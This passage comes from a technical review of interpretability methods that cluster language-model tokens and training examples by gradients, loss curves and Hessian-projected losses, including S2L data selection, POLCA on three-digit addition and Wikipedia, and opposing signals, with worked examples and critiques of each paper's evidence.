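4. They calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, about 50 million in all, and converted each angle into a similarity between 0 and 1.
5. They ran spectral clustering on these similarities. This method treats the tokens as a network with stronger links between more similar tokens, and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest. They set the number of groups to 400.

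Many, but not all, of the clusters make sense. One contains different numbers that all continue a sequence. Most contain occurrences of a single token, usually predicted for the same reason. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, the clusters include "time" after "Once upon a", commas after phrases like "A few moments later", and nouns that have already appeared in the story.

The many single-token clusters are a weakness. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which clusters Pythia's tokens by a related measure, identifies the same feature. Two predictions of the same token push the model's output in the same direction, which also affects the gradients in earlier layers. Their gradients may therefore be similar even if the model arrives at the token in different ways.

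The opposite problem, where tokens share a mechanism but have dissimilar gradients, may be worse. Michaud and colleagues excluded tokens that complete a three-token sequence from earlier in the context, partly because early experiments had trouble clustering them together. Induction heads, the best-established case of a shared mechanism, should help most with these tokens. If gradients can't group them, low gradient similarity isn't good evidence that two tokens use different mechanisms.

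The synthetic problem provides a check, since its skills are known. Pairs from the same subtask did have more similar gradients on average than pairs from different subtasks. But the method didn't recover how common the subtasks were. On a plot of cluster size against rank with logarithmic axes, the slope should have been −1.4 but was about −1.1. For Pythia, the expected slope was −1.08 and the measured slope was −1.24, which Michaud and colleagues consider within their margin of error. This agreement doesn't mean much, because the method was off by about 0.3 on the synthetic problem, where the correct slope was known.

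Their method assumes that each token needs only one skill. They call this assumption likely unrealistic and describe the method as "neither very principled nor scalable". *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) objects that clustering gradients doesn't decompose them. If a token needs two skills whose gradients are orthogonal and equally large, its gradient lies halfway between them, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, but the algorithm still has to put it in one cluster. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the quanta found this way often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

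Gradients also change during training. *ClusterUCB* (2025), a study of data selection for fine-tuning, clustered examples by gradient once at the start and found that, on most benchmarks, the clusters became less useful as training went on. Michaud and colleagues' clusters come from a single checkpoint, so they don't show whether the tokens in a cluster were learned together.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups examples by estimates of how much each part of the network contributes to a prediction. It also compares these groups with random ones, a control that the earlier study lacked. When the researchers mixed examples of different tasks for GPT-2, each cluster contained examples of only one task. For variants of the same task, the method was informative when the mechanisms differed most clearly, but subtler differences were hard to distinguish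 from the results of random splitting.

### Choosing training examples by their loss curves

Yang and colleagues wanted to fine-tune large models on less data. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, here on mathematics problems with worked answers. They work with whole examples rather than tokens, and an example's loss is the negative log-probability of its full answer.

They fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-70M, and recorded the loss on every training example every 500 steps. They then clustered the unscaled curves by Euclidean distance, using k-means with 100 clusters, and randomly drew the same number of examples from each cluster, as far as the cluster sizes allowed. Finally, they trained a larger model on the selected examples. The idea is that examples with similar gradients have similar effects on a model, so a few from each cluster can represent the rest.

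Their theorem limits the distance between the gradients of examples i and j in the large model:

‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖ ≤ (2ε′ + 2CD²) / d, where ε′ = ε + 2δ

- ε is the largest allowed distance between the two examples' loss curves in the small model.
- δ is the largest allowed distance between an example's curve in the small model and its curve in the large one.
- C limits the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The proof treats each example's loss as a quadratic function of the weights.
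- D limits how far the weights move during fine-tuning.
- d is the minimum distance between the weights at the two checkpoints that the proof compares.

The two-phrase model is a counterexample. Its curves are identical, so ε is 0. If the same model serves as the small and the large one, δ is 0 too. The losses are straight lines, so C is 0. The theorem then says that the gradients must be identical, but the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. (Adding a slight curvature of 0.01 only raises the limit to about 0.03.)

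The last step of the proof is wrong. The earlier steps bound the dot product of gᵢ − gⱼ with the change in the weights between the two checkpoints. Dividing by the length of that change bounds only the component of gᵢ − gⱼ along it, but the last step uses this as a bound on the whole difference. In the example, the gradients differ by (−1, 1) and the weights change by (1, 1), so the dot product is 0, and scaling up the gradient difference would not change that.

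The assumption about δ is also doubtful in practice. Yang and colleagues show that examples from the same Pythia-70M cluster also have similar curves in Pythia-2.8B, but they note that the trends may differ between the two models. If the trends do differ, δ isn't small. For choosing data, it may be enough that the examples stay similar to each other.

The method does seem to work. Here are the results for Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, after the same number of training steps in each case:

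| Fine-tuning data | Average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5% |
| 50,000 random examples | 54.1% |
| 50,000 examples chosen by S2L | 57.3% |
| All 262,040 examples | 57.7% |

For the smaller Pythia-410M, 30,000 selected examples were enough to beat the full dataset. S2L also outperformed random selection when the task was summarizing radiology reports.

But this doesn't resolve the problem with the theorem, because Yang and colleagues didn't measure how similar the gradients were within their clusters. Sampling evenly from clusters could help just by mixing easy and hard problems, or different question formats. The curves were unscaled, so the clusters should at least separate problems by difficulty. A useful control would be to cluster the examples by average loss alone and see how much of the 3-point gain over random selection remains.

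Yang and colleagues argue that examples in the same cluster need the same knowledge or skill. One mathematical topic dominates most of their clusters, more so than in clusters based on the internal representations of a fine-tuned Phi-2. But the topics can be broad. For example, one cluster described as algebra contains two word problems about dividing up swims and cleaning time, and a question about the perimeter of a fractal snowflake.

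Texts on the same topic don't necessarily have similar gradients either. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of texts in Llama-2-7B and found that similarity of meaning, measured from the model's input representations, poorly predicted gradient similarity. It computed gradients only for a small set of weights added for fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for the full network.

A later paper with the same senior researcher as S2L, *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories* (Naharas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), covers models that process both images and text. The researchers track how strongly each example's text attends to its image during training, and cluster those curves instead of the loss curves. They argue that in models with billions of weights, comparing full gradients becomes uninformative and takes too much computation.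 The lack of information would also be a problem for judging loss-curve clusters by gradient similarity.

*The Loss Kernel* (2025) suggests another standard, which is to change a trained network's weights slightly in many random ways and measure how strongly the losses on different inputs vary together. Training moves the weights along a single path, and in the two-phrase model that path always raises u and v by the same amount. Random changes would move u without v, so the losses on "time" and "gentlemen" would no longer vary together.

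## Three-digit addition: a test in which the skills are known

Nobody knows for certain which tokens in ordinary text depend on the same mechanism, so it is hard to tell whether a clustering is right. Kangaslahti and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model to add three-digit numbers, a task whose steps are easy to label. Clustering the unmodified loss curves partly recovered the position of each digit in the answer, but not whether the digit depended on a carry. They then split each token's loss into contributions from different directions of change in the weights, and found clusters that consisted almost entirely of digits that depend on a carry.

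These clusters are much purer than chance would produce. It is less clear that predicting the tokens in a cluster depends on a shared mechanism that isn't needed to predict other tokens.

### Digits and carries

The task comes from *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), which studies the order in which models learn. The paper uses addition problems such as 106 + 071 and treats each digit of the answer as a separate skill. A model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when half of its training problems asked for the tens digit instead.

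They also tried clustering by loss on another artificial task, in which a model follows a chain of statements like "b is the opposite of y" to work out whether a variable is 0 or 1. Each position in the chain counts as a skill. Clustering the examples by their losses over ten training runs recovered the skills with 61% accuracy, compared with at most 39% for clustering by embeddings, which are vectors that represent the text. Random guessing among the five positions would get about 20%. But later positions take more reasoning steps, so the loss curves may have separated the examples by difficulty.

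Kangaslahti and colleagues' model writes all four digits of the answer, starting with the thousands. Each digit is one token with two labels, its position and whether a carry comes in from the column to its right. Here are the labels for 907 + 526 = 1433:

| Position | Digits in the column | Carry comes in | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | None | Yes | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 + 5 | No | 4 |
| Tens | 0 + 2 | Yes | 3 |
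| Ones | 7 + 6 | No | 3 |

The model writes from left to right, so it can't add the way children learn to at school. It has to compute whether the ones digits produce a carry before it writes the ones digit of the answer.

The model is a transformer with three layers and about 9.5 million weights. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained it for 10,000 steps, with 64 problems per step, and tested it on 1,250 problems, which gives 5,000 output tokens. According to the main text, they measured the loss on each token every 20 steps, but a table of settings gives an interval of 5.

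This design removes digit frequency, one of the usual confounds. If the digits of the two numbers are uniformly random, all ten output digits are equally common in the tens and hundreds places, with or without a carry. Carry tokens therefore can't form a cluster just because their digits are more common.

### Why the exact loss curves don't reveal carries

Exact-loss clustering groups tokens by their loss curves without splitting the loss into parts. On the addition task, HDBSCAN found two clusters. Two clusters can't separate all four digit positions, but Kangaslahti and colleagues find that they recover the positions to a substantial degree. This is expected because the positions differ in difficulty. For example, the thousands digit is always 0 or 1, so a guess is right about half the time.

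A cluster's homogeneity, the share of its tokens that have a carry coming in, measures how well it captures carrying. A cluster counts only if more than 85% of its carries are in the tens or hundreds place. Otherwise a method could score well just by finding the answers that start with 1, since a carry into the thousands place always produces a 1 there.

The best exact-loss cluster has a homogeneity of 0.514. To interpret this number, we need to know how common carries are in the first place. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, and another 10 add up to exactly 9, which produces a carry only if one also comes in. With uniform digits, the chance of a carry is therefore:

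- Into the tens place: 0.45
- Into the hundreds place: 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.495

A random mixture of tens and hundreds tokens would have a homogeneity of about 0.47, and a cluster of hundreds tokens alone would have about 0.50. So 0.514 is close to chance. Clustering the change in loss between checkpoints gives 0.524, which is hardly better.

Loss curves reveal little about carries because learning to detect them lowers the loss both with and without a carry. Suppose the model has learned to add the two digits in a column but can't yet detect a carry. For 0 + 2 in the tens place, it can only divide its probability between 2 and 3. If its probabilities match the true frequencies, its loss is −log₂(0.45) = 1.15 bits when there is a carry and −log₂(0.55) = 0.86 bits when there isn't. Once it learns to detect carries, both losses fall to nearly zero at the same time.

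Tokens without a carry also depend on the check for a carry, so their loss curves should look much like those of carry tokens. In Kangaslahti and colleagues' model, the two kinds of curve are hard to distinguish. If clustering is meant to find tokens that share a mechanism, grouping both kinds of token together may be correct.

### Splitting the loss by direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues' method, Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), first appeared in an earlier version of their paper, *Loss in the Crowd*. POLCA builds on a method for dividing a change in loss among a network's weights. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) used that earlier method in *LCA* to see which weights lowered the loss and which raised it at each point in training, and found that some entire layers raised it overall.

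POLCA divides the loss among directions instead of single weights. A direction is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. For example, in a network with two weights, moving along the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the first weight by 0.6 for every 0.8 added to the second. POLCA also divides the loss on each token separately, while Lan and colleagues' method works on the loss over a whole dataset.

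To choose the directions, Kangaslahti and colleagues use the Hessian, which describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. It is a table with one row and one column per weight. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j increases. For a network with two weights, the Hessian might be:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight 1** | 14 | 12 |
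| **Weight 2** | 12 | 21 |

Multiplying this table by the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives (18, 24), which is 30 times the same direction. A direction that the Hessian only stretches is an eigenvector, and the stretch factor, here 30, is the curvature of the loss along it. The other eigenvector is (0.8, −0.6), with a curvature of 5. The top eigenvector is the one with the greatest curvature, here (0.6, 0.8).

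The full procedure has five steps:

1. Every 200 training steps, POLCA finds the top eigenvector of the Hessian, after removing the directions it has already chosen. This gives 50 directions, all at right angles to each other. The full Hessian would have about 90 trillion entries, so the calculation uses a shortcut that never writes it out.
2. For each token and each direction, POLCA estimates how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along that direction.
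3. It adds up these changes over training. The running total is the token's projected loss for that direction.
4. It discards any direction along which the average projected loss rises over training. For each remaining direction, it also drops the tokens whose own projected loss rises. This removes 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens on average.
5. It runs HDBSCAN on the remaining projected loss curves, separately for each direction.

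Because each direction has its own clusters, a token that needs several skills can belong to several clusters.

### One projection with small numbers

The estimate in the second step is

change along b ≈ (g · b)(m · b) + ½ c (m · b)²

where b is the direction, scaled to length 1, g is the gradient of the token's loss, m is the movement of the weights between the two checkpoints, and c is the curvature of the token's loss along b. The first term is the slope along the direction times the distance moved. The second corrects for the slope changing along the way.

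Suppose the two weights move by m = (0.1, 0.05). The movement along (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1. The movement along (0.8, −0.6) is 0.05. Now take two tokens, P and Q, with different gradients and consider only the first term:

| Token | Gradient | Change along (0.6, 0.8) | Change along (0.8, −0.6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (−5, 0) | −3 × 0.1 = −0.3 | −4 × 0.05 = −0.2 | −0.5 |
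| Q | (−3, −4) | −5 × 0.1 = −0.5 | 0 × 0.05 = 0 | −0.5 |

The exact loss falls by the same amount for both tokens, so clustering on exact loss can't distinguish them. Clustering on the projected losses can, because all of Q's improvement comes from movement along (0.6, 0.8), while P's comes from both directions. If P's loss has a curvature of 30 along (0.6, 0.8), the second term adds ½ × 30 × 0.1² = 0.15, so P's loss falls by 0.15 along that direction instead of 0.3.

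Calculating the curvature for every token would take too much computation. Kangaslahti and colleagues instead scale the curvature of the overall loss by how quickly the token's slope changes compared with the average slope. This assumes that each token's Hessian has the same eigenvectors as the overall one, which they acknowledge is unlikely. The approximation had a typical error of 0.145 on a sample of 400 tokens, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how large the term usually is.

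Fortunately, the second term makes little difference to the clusters. (A table comparing the curves with and without it gives a cosine similarity of 0.0005 and a distance of 0.9999, yet the caption calls the curves very similar. The two numbers have probably been swapped.)

The choice of directions matters more. In the earlier example of "Once upon a time" and "Ladies and gentlemen", each loss depended on its own weight, and both weights rose by 0.1 per step. If the two directions are the two weights, POLCA separates the tokens immediately. If the directions are instead (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length 1, both losses fall by 0.1 per step along the first direction, and the weights don't move along the second. The projected losses of the two tokens are then identical in both directions, even though the tokens depend on separate weights.

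Kangaslahti and colleagues say the best choice of directions is an open question. They note that a top eigenvector could combine several concepts, and that directions that aren't at right angles might represent concepts more cleanly.

### How pure the carry clusters are

On the addition task, the first direction mainly separates the thousands digits. The second direction gives a cluster of carries with a homogeneity of 0.903, and two other clusters score higher. Kangaslahti and colleagues compared POLCA with several alternatives. This table gives the cluster with the highest homogeneity for each. Recall is the share of carries that are in that cluster, and F1 is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and recall, which is high only if both are.

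| What the clustering uses | Homogeneity | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0.617 |
| Change in exact loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0.678 |
| Squared slope along each Hessian direction | 0.664 | 0.947 | 0.781 |
| Loss change allocated to single weights | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.782 |
| POLCA without the second term | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.848 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.838 |

POLCA's best cluster is almost entirely carries. Some of its advantage comes from having more clusters to pick the best from, since exact-loss clustering produced only two and POLCA produced several for each of up to 50 directions. But this can't explain most of the difference. If POLCA had drawn 150 clusters of 150 tokens each at random from the tens and hundreds places, the best of them would have a homogeneity of only about 0.58.

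The comparison with single weights is less convincing. Kangaslahti and colleagues used the 50 weights with the largest values at the end of training, whereas each POLCA direction can combine all 9.5 million. A weight can also be large without having moved much or affected the loss on carries. The gap is also much smaller by F1, at 0.838 against 0.782.

Kangaslahti and colleagues leave HDBSCAN's outliers out of the recall calculation, so a value of about 0.74 does not mean that the cluster contains three quarters of all carries. With uniform digits, there should be about 1,800 carries among the 5,000 tokens. To contain 76% of them at a homogeneity of 0.90, the second direction's cluster would need more than 1,500 tokens, but the clusters in the plot of that direction have only a few hundred each. The recall figure therefore seems to exclude the tokens that POLCA had already dropped as well,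 and the cluster probably contains less than a third of all carries.

The settings also favour POLCA somewhat. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings that worked best on the addition task, and chose the Hessian directions because they outperformed several alternatives on it. Testing the same settings on a second task with known skills, or on the same task with a different random seed, would be useful.

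### Random directions also find carries

The most informative control replaces the Hessian directions with random ones that are still at right angles to each other. If the skill of carrying develops along a special direction, random directions should be much worse for detecting it.

| Directions | Homogeneity of the three best clusters | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.902, 0.858, 0.838 | 0.655, 0.533, 0.586 |
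| Hessian, checkpoints in random order | 0.856, 0.852, 0.834 | 0.699, 0.734, 0.730 |
| Hessian | 0.973, 0.946, 0.903 | 0.736, 0.773, 0.762 |

Random directions do almost as well on homogeneity, and much better than exact loss or single weights, which changes what the homogeneity result means. Kangaslahti and colleagues find the performance of random directions encouraging, because they take far less computation and might make the method practical for larger models.

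The movement of the weights along a given direction is the same for every token. So in the first term of the formula, which accounts for nearly all of POLCA's success, tokens differ only in their slope along that direction. A projected loss curve is therefore mostly a record of one component of the token's gradient over training. If carry tokens have similar gradients that differ from those of other tokens, many directions, including random ones, will separate the two groups to some extent.

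This is good evidence that gradients contain information about carries that the loss curves lack, but much weaker evidence that the top eigenvectors of the Hessian correspond to particular skills. The control with shuffled checkpoints doesn't help much here, because it still uses eigenvectors from the same checkpoints and probably covers many of the same directions.

### What separates a carry from no carry

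POLCA separates the tokens with a carry from those without one, which is puzzling if every tens digit depends on the same check for a carry. This is probably because some weight changes affect the two kinds of token in opposite ways. A change that makes the model more likely to add 1 lowers the loss when there is a carry and raises it when there isn't.

POLCA drops the tokens whose projected loss rises before clustering. Along a direction like this, it would remove most tokens without a carry, and nearly all of the remaining tens and hundreds tokens would be carries. HDBSCAN would then have few tokens without a carry left to separate out. The right baseline for the 0.973 would be the share of carries among the tokens that remain, which could be well above 0.47. Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report this share.

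The squared slope's best homogeneity is only 0.664, which fits this explanation. The squared slope uses the same Hessian directions but discards the sign, so it can't distinguish a token whose loss falls along a direction from one whose loss rises equally fast. It also ignores how far the weights moved, so the missing sign may not be the whole reason for the low score.

The carry clusters still correspond to a real category in the data, which exact-loss clustering misses. But the tokens in a carry cluster may have in common only that their loss falls when the model adds 1 more often. Alternatively, the model may have a separate component for adding the 1 after it has detected a carry, in which case only carry tokens would depend on that component. The clusters are compatible with both possibilities.

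### Hidden breakthroughs

Kangaslahti and colleagues also use POLCA to argue that models keep making sudden advances after the exact loss has flattened out. They locate a breakthrough at the time t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is a token's loss or projected loss and Δ is 100 steps. A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the average of these times over its tokens is later than step 1,000, which is where the mean exact loss levels off.

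| What the clustering uses | Share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0 |
| Change in exact loss | 0 |
| Loss change allocated to single weights | 0.019 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.031 |
| Squared slope along each Hessian direction | 0.284 |
| POLCA, Hessian with shuffled checkpoints | 0.304 |
| POLCA without the second term | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.355 |

The Hessian directions matter a great deal here, since clustering with random directions finds carries but almost no late breakthroughs. Kangaslahti and colleagues also attribute POLCA's result mostly to the choice of directions, because even the squared slope gives 0.284 with these directions. The zeros for exact loss mean little, since the threshold is defined as the point after which the exact loss hardly changes.

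The formula itself has a problem. Kangaslahti and colleagues describe it as finding the start of a breakthrough, but on a falling curve it finds the end. Here is a loss that falls from 4 to 1, with Δ set to one checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Formula | – | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |

The drop begins after checkpoint 3, where the formula gives its lowest value. The maximum is at checkpoint 6, where the loss stops falling.

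The mistake probably comes from reusing a formula meant for rising curves. Kangaslahti and colleagues credit the formula to the paper that supplied the addition task, but it appears in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study of grammar by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023). That study uses it to locate sudden improvements in two accuracy scores. If the curve in the table rose from 1 to 4 instead, the formula's maximum would be at checkpoint 3, where the rise begins.

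If the code matches the printed formula, some of the hidden breakthroughs may have started before the exact loss flattened. A projected loss that fell steadily from step 500 to step 1,100 would get a breakthrough time of 1,100 and count as hidden. Finding the minimum instead of the maximum would fix this. The published figures don't show how much the 0.355 would change.

The formula also returns a time for every curve, even one that only jitters. If the times for such curves were spread evenly over the 10,000 steps, they would average around step 5,000, so a cluster of these curves would count as having a hidden breakthrough. Brief dips score especially high. A loss that falls from 4 to 3 and returns to 4 at the next checkpoint scores 2 at the dip, twice the maximum score for the lasting drop in the table.

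Kangaslahti and colleagues note that the top Hessian eigenvectors probably reflect local oscillation, in which the weights swing back and forth across a steep valley in the loss. They discard directions along which the average projected loss rises, but a direction can oscillate and still show a small net fall. Random directions would mostly average out such swings, so their low figure of 0.031 doesn't rule out oscillation as the source of the late breakthroughs.

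If a token's exact loss is flat during a hidden breakthrough, the contributions from all directions must add up to about zero, so a drop along one direction has to come with rises along others. The drop therefore does not improve the model's prediction at that time. It could reflect the kind of concealed change of mechanism that Chang and colleagues warn about, or it could be two movements that cancel out and have no significance for the task.

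Projected losses in this experiment seem to cancel each other a lot. In the plot for the second direction, one cluster's projected loss falls to about −4 nats, although guessing at random among ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3 nats. Rises along other directions, or errors in the approximation, must account for the difference. A projected loss is therefore not simply the part of a token's loss that one skill contributes.

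### Changing the model instead of watching it

Kangaslahti and colleagues didn't change the addition model to see which predictions suffer, but related studies have run such tests. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* removed individual features that its models had learned before their loss fell, and found that the models needed those features to perform the task.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied BERT, a model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. At a consistent point in training, some of its attention heads suddenly begin to focus on words that are grammatically linked, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To test whether the second change depends on the first, the researchers added a term to the training loss that penalized attention between linked words.

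After 100,000 steps, the models with the penalty scored 67% on the grammar test, compared with 74% for ordinary models, and their loss was 2.02 instead of 1.77. This supports the idea that the model needs these heads to learn grammar. But when the researchers removed the penalty after the first 3,000 steps, the final loss was 1.75, slightly lower than in ordinary training. They suggest that the grammatical heads compete early on with another useful strategy. They would not have seen this competition from the order of the two changes alone.

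Researchers could easily run a similar test for addition by moving the trained model's weights back along the direction that gave the carry cluster and measuring the loss on tokens with and without a carry. If the direction controls a component used only for carries, the loss should rise on carry tokens and stay about the same on the others. If it mainly controls how likely the model is to add 1, the loss should rise on carry tokens and fall on the others. If it helps the model detect carries, the loss should rise on both.

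## English Wikipedia: clusters without known answers

Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA, their method of splitting each token's loss by direction, to a model of English Wikipedia. Unlike addition, this text has no known answers to check the clusters against. Many of the clusters have a recognizable grammatical pattern, but the study lacks the comparisons needed to tell whether the tokens in a cluster share a mechanism or just a similar frequency or difficulty.

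### One simple skill in the exact loss

The model is a transformer with three layers and about 40 million weights. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained it for 14,000 steps on about 115 million tokens of Wikipedia text from March 2022. They measured the loss on 12,600 test tokens every 200 steps and split it along 30 directions, which they took from the Hessian at different points in training. (A table of settings gives one new direction every 750 steps, which would produce only 18 or 19 directions, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.)

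Exact-loss clustering revealed sudden changes only very early in training and found just one simple skill, continuing nouns that consist of several tokens. These tokens would probably stand out even without a shared mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues' model learned the second halves of words in the first of its five stages, and Chang and colleagues found that later pieces of words end up with relatively low surprisal. If exact-loss clustering mainly sorts tokens by difficulty, we would expect it to group tokens that become easy early.

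Induction heads could have provided a check, since a three-layer model is deep enough to form them. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that they form after about 6,100 updates if each batch has 64 sequences of 128 tokens, as the training settings imply. A drop in loss on repeated names around that point would have been a known answer to look for. But this model's learning rate was very low, so the heads may have formed later or not at all. Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report looking for them.

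### Grammatical clusters along single directions

Splitting the loss gave more varied results. As in the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded the directions along which the average projected loss rose, leaving 26 of 30. Of these, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple part-of-speech label.

They describe one cluster as cases where the model predicts "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The cluster's projected loss changes suddenly, while the exact loss on the same tokens declines smoothly. Another direction separates appositives from similar noun phrases, such as items in a list. An appositive renames the noun before it, like "the capital of France" in "Paris, the capital of France, lies on the Seine". In "Paris, London and Rome", "London" also follows a name and a comma, but it refers to a different city.

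The clustering impressively separated two constructions that look very alike without using any information about grammar. Token frequency could partly explain the split, though. Appositives often begin with "a" or "the", whereas list items on Wikipedia are often names. If the clusters contain the first words of these phrases, the appositive cluster has many very common tokens and the list cluster has many rare ones.

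### How much the labels show

Kangaslahti and colleagues labeled the clusters using spaCy, a program that tags words with their parts of speech. They tagged each test token and the three tokens before it. For each of these four positions, they found the smallest set of tags that covers 70% of the cluster, and kept only labels with one or two tags. For example, if more than 70% of a cluster's tokens come right after a comma, its label is "token after punctuation".

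The clusters aren't arbitrary, because a random cluster would rarely pass this test. No two parts of speech come close to covering 70% of English text. But grouping tokens by frequency alone could also produce grammatical labels, since a cluster of rare words could easily be 70% nouns and names, and a cluster of very common words could be mostly prepositions and articles.

The count of 22 directions is also hard to interpret. A direction counts if at least one of its clusters has a simple label, and Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report how many clusters had none. If each direction had five clusters, and each cluster had about a 31% chance of having a simple label, we would expect about 22 of the 26 directions to count. Several directions may also pick out the same tokens, as happened with carries, so the 22 directions may represent fewer than 22 skills.

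The researchers wrote the more specific descriptions themselves. They looked at the most frequent tokens in each cluster and at the ten examples closest to its medoid, the member with the most central curve. They chose a description that fitted both these examples and the automatic label. Every cluster has at least 300 tokens, so ten examples are at most about 3% of a cluster, and central examples are probably the least likely to be exceptions to the description.

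The "to" and "from" cluster must contain many other tokens unless POLCA's filter for rising projected losses kept nearly all occurrences of these two words for this direction. The words make up roughly 3% of English text, which would be fewer than 400 of the 12,600 test tokens. The filter removes 53% of the tokens per direction on average. If it removed "to" and "from" at that rate, fewer than 200 would remain, too few to form a cluster even if all of them followed a first clause.

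Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the refined labels are hard to verify automatically. A fairer check would settle on the description first, then test how well it fits random tokens from inside and outside the cluster.

The rule can also miss real skills. A cluster of tokens that the model copies from earlier in the passage might include names, verbs and punctuation. It would need too many tags to get a label, even though the model predicts all of its tokens by the same well-understood mechanism. Kangaslahti and colleagues say that the directions without simple labels probably contain interpretable clusters too.

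### The missing comparisons

Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report how common each part of speech is in the test sample or among the tokens POLCA keeps. If half of the tokens kept for some direction were prepositions, a cluster with 70% prepositions would be much less remarkable. A cluster's label could therefore partly reflect which tokens the filter kept, rather than how the clustering grouped them.

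The researchers also don't compare the clusters with other tokens of similar frequency. Frequency is the obvious explanation to rule out, since part of speech explained little beyond frequency and 5-gram probability in regressions by Chang and colleagues. Those regressions concerned exact loss, so part of speech could matter more along single directions. Random directions would be another useful control, but the researchers tried them only on addition, where clustering along random directions recovered carries almost as well as clustering along the Hessian directions.

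The text results come from a single training run, with no ablations. They are good evidence that tokens in similar grammatical contexts can have similar projected loss curves. They don't show that another run would produce the same clusters, or that removing some part of the network would harm predictions in one cluster more than predictions outside it. The clusters are best treated as hypotheses about mechanisms, which later experiments could test.

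### Clusters that mirror each other

The projected losses of the appositive and list-item clusters tend to move in opposite directions. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) describes a similar opposition in exact losses. Rosenfeld, who also co-wrote the Wikipedia study, and Risteski tracked the loss on every training example and picked out those whose loss rose or fell most in a single step. Many of these outliers formed what they call opposing signals, which are pairs of groups that share a prominent feature but pull the weights in opposite directions.

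Most of their experiments used image classifiers. A picture with a blue sky often shows a plane, but sometimes it shows a bird. Strengthening the link between sky and planes lowers the loss on the planes and raises it on the birds. The next training step can overshoot the other way, so the two losses swing back and forth. The swings can grow until the overall loss spikes.

Rosenfeld and Risteski also found opposing signals in text when they trained GPT-2 on web pages. For example, some passages continue after a colon with a line break and others with "the", and writers differ on whether a full stop goes before or after a closing quotation mark.

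An invented example shows how this produces mirrored curves. Suppose that a line break follows 70% of colons and "the" follows the other 30%. At the first four checkpoints, the model can't tell the two kinds of passage apart, so it gives the line break the same probability after every colon. At the fifth, it uses the rest of the passage and gives the right token a probability of 0.95. The losses are in bits:

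| Checkpoint | Probability of a line break | Loss on line breaks | Loss on "the" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Up to checkpoint 4, one loss falls whenever the other rises, because both depend on the same probability. Clustering by loss or by change in loss would tend to separate these tokens, like "leys" and "Potter" at the induction bump, so two clusters with mirrored curves may result from a single mechanism. Clustering by absolute changes in loss could group these tokens together.

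Appositives and list items could be related in the same way. After a name and a comma, a weight change that makes an appositive more likely makes another list item less likely. The mechanism they share could be very general. In a small text model, Rosenfeld and Risteski found that the layer that converts tokens into vectors accounts for much of the top eigenvector of the Hessian. If the same is true of the Wikipedia model, a direction might mainly change the comma's vector and so affect many predictions that follow a comma, even if they have little else in common.

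Kangaslahti and colleagues observe that the falls in mirrored clusters are generally larger than the opposing rises. This is partly because POLCA drops tokens whose projected loss ends higher than it began. If a cluster's projected loss fell overall, the filter would remove any exact mirror image of it. The dropped tokens may therefore include those whose loss moved most strongly in the opposite direction to a cluster's.

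### When a rise in loss is not forgetting

Mirrored clusters don't show that any prediction got worse, because projected losses along different directions can cancel out. But exact losses do rise often. In the image classifiers that Rosenfeld and Risteski trained, the loss rose on about half of all training examples at each step.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much such rises cancel out improvements in language models with 14 to 472 million parameters. They used held-out web text and defined the cancellation as

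D = 1 − |Δℓ₁ + Δℓ₂ + … + Δℓ_N| / (|Δℓ₁| + |Δℓ₂| + … + |Δℓ_N|)

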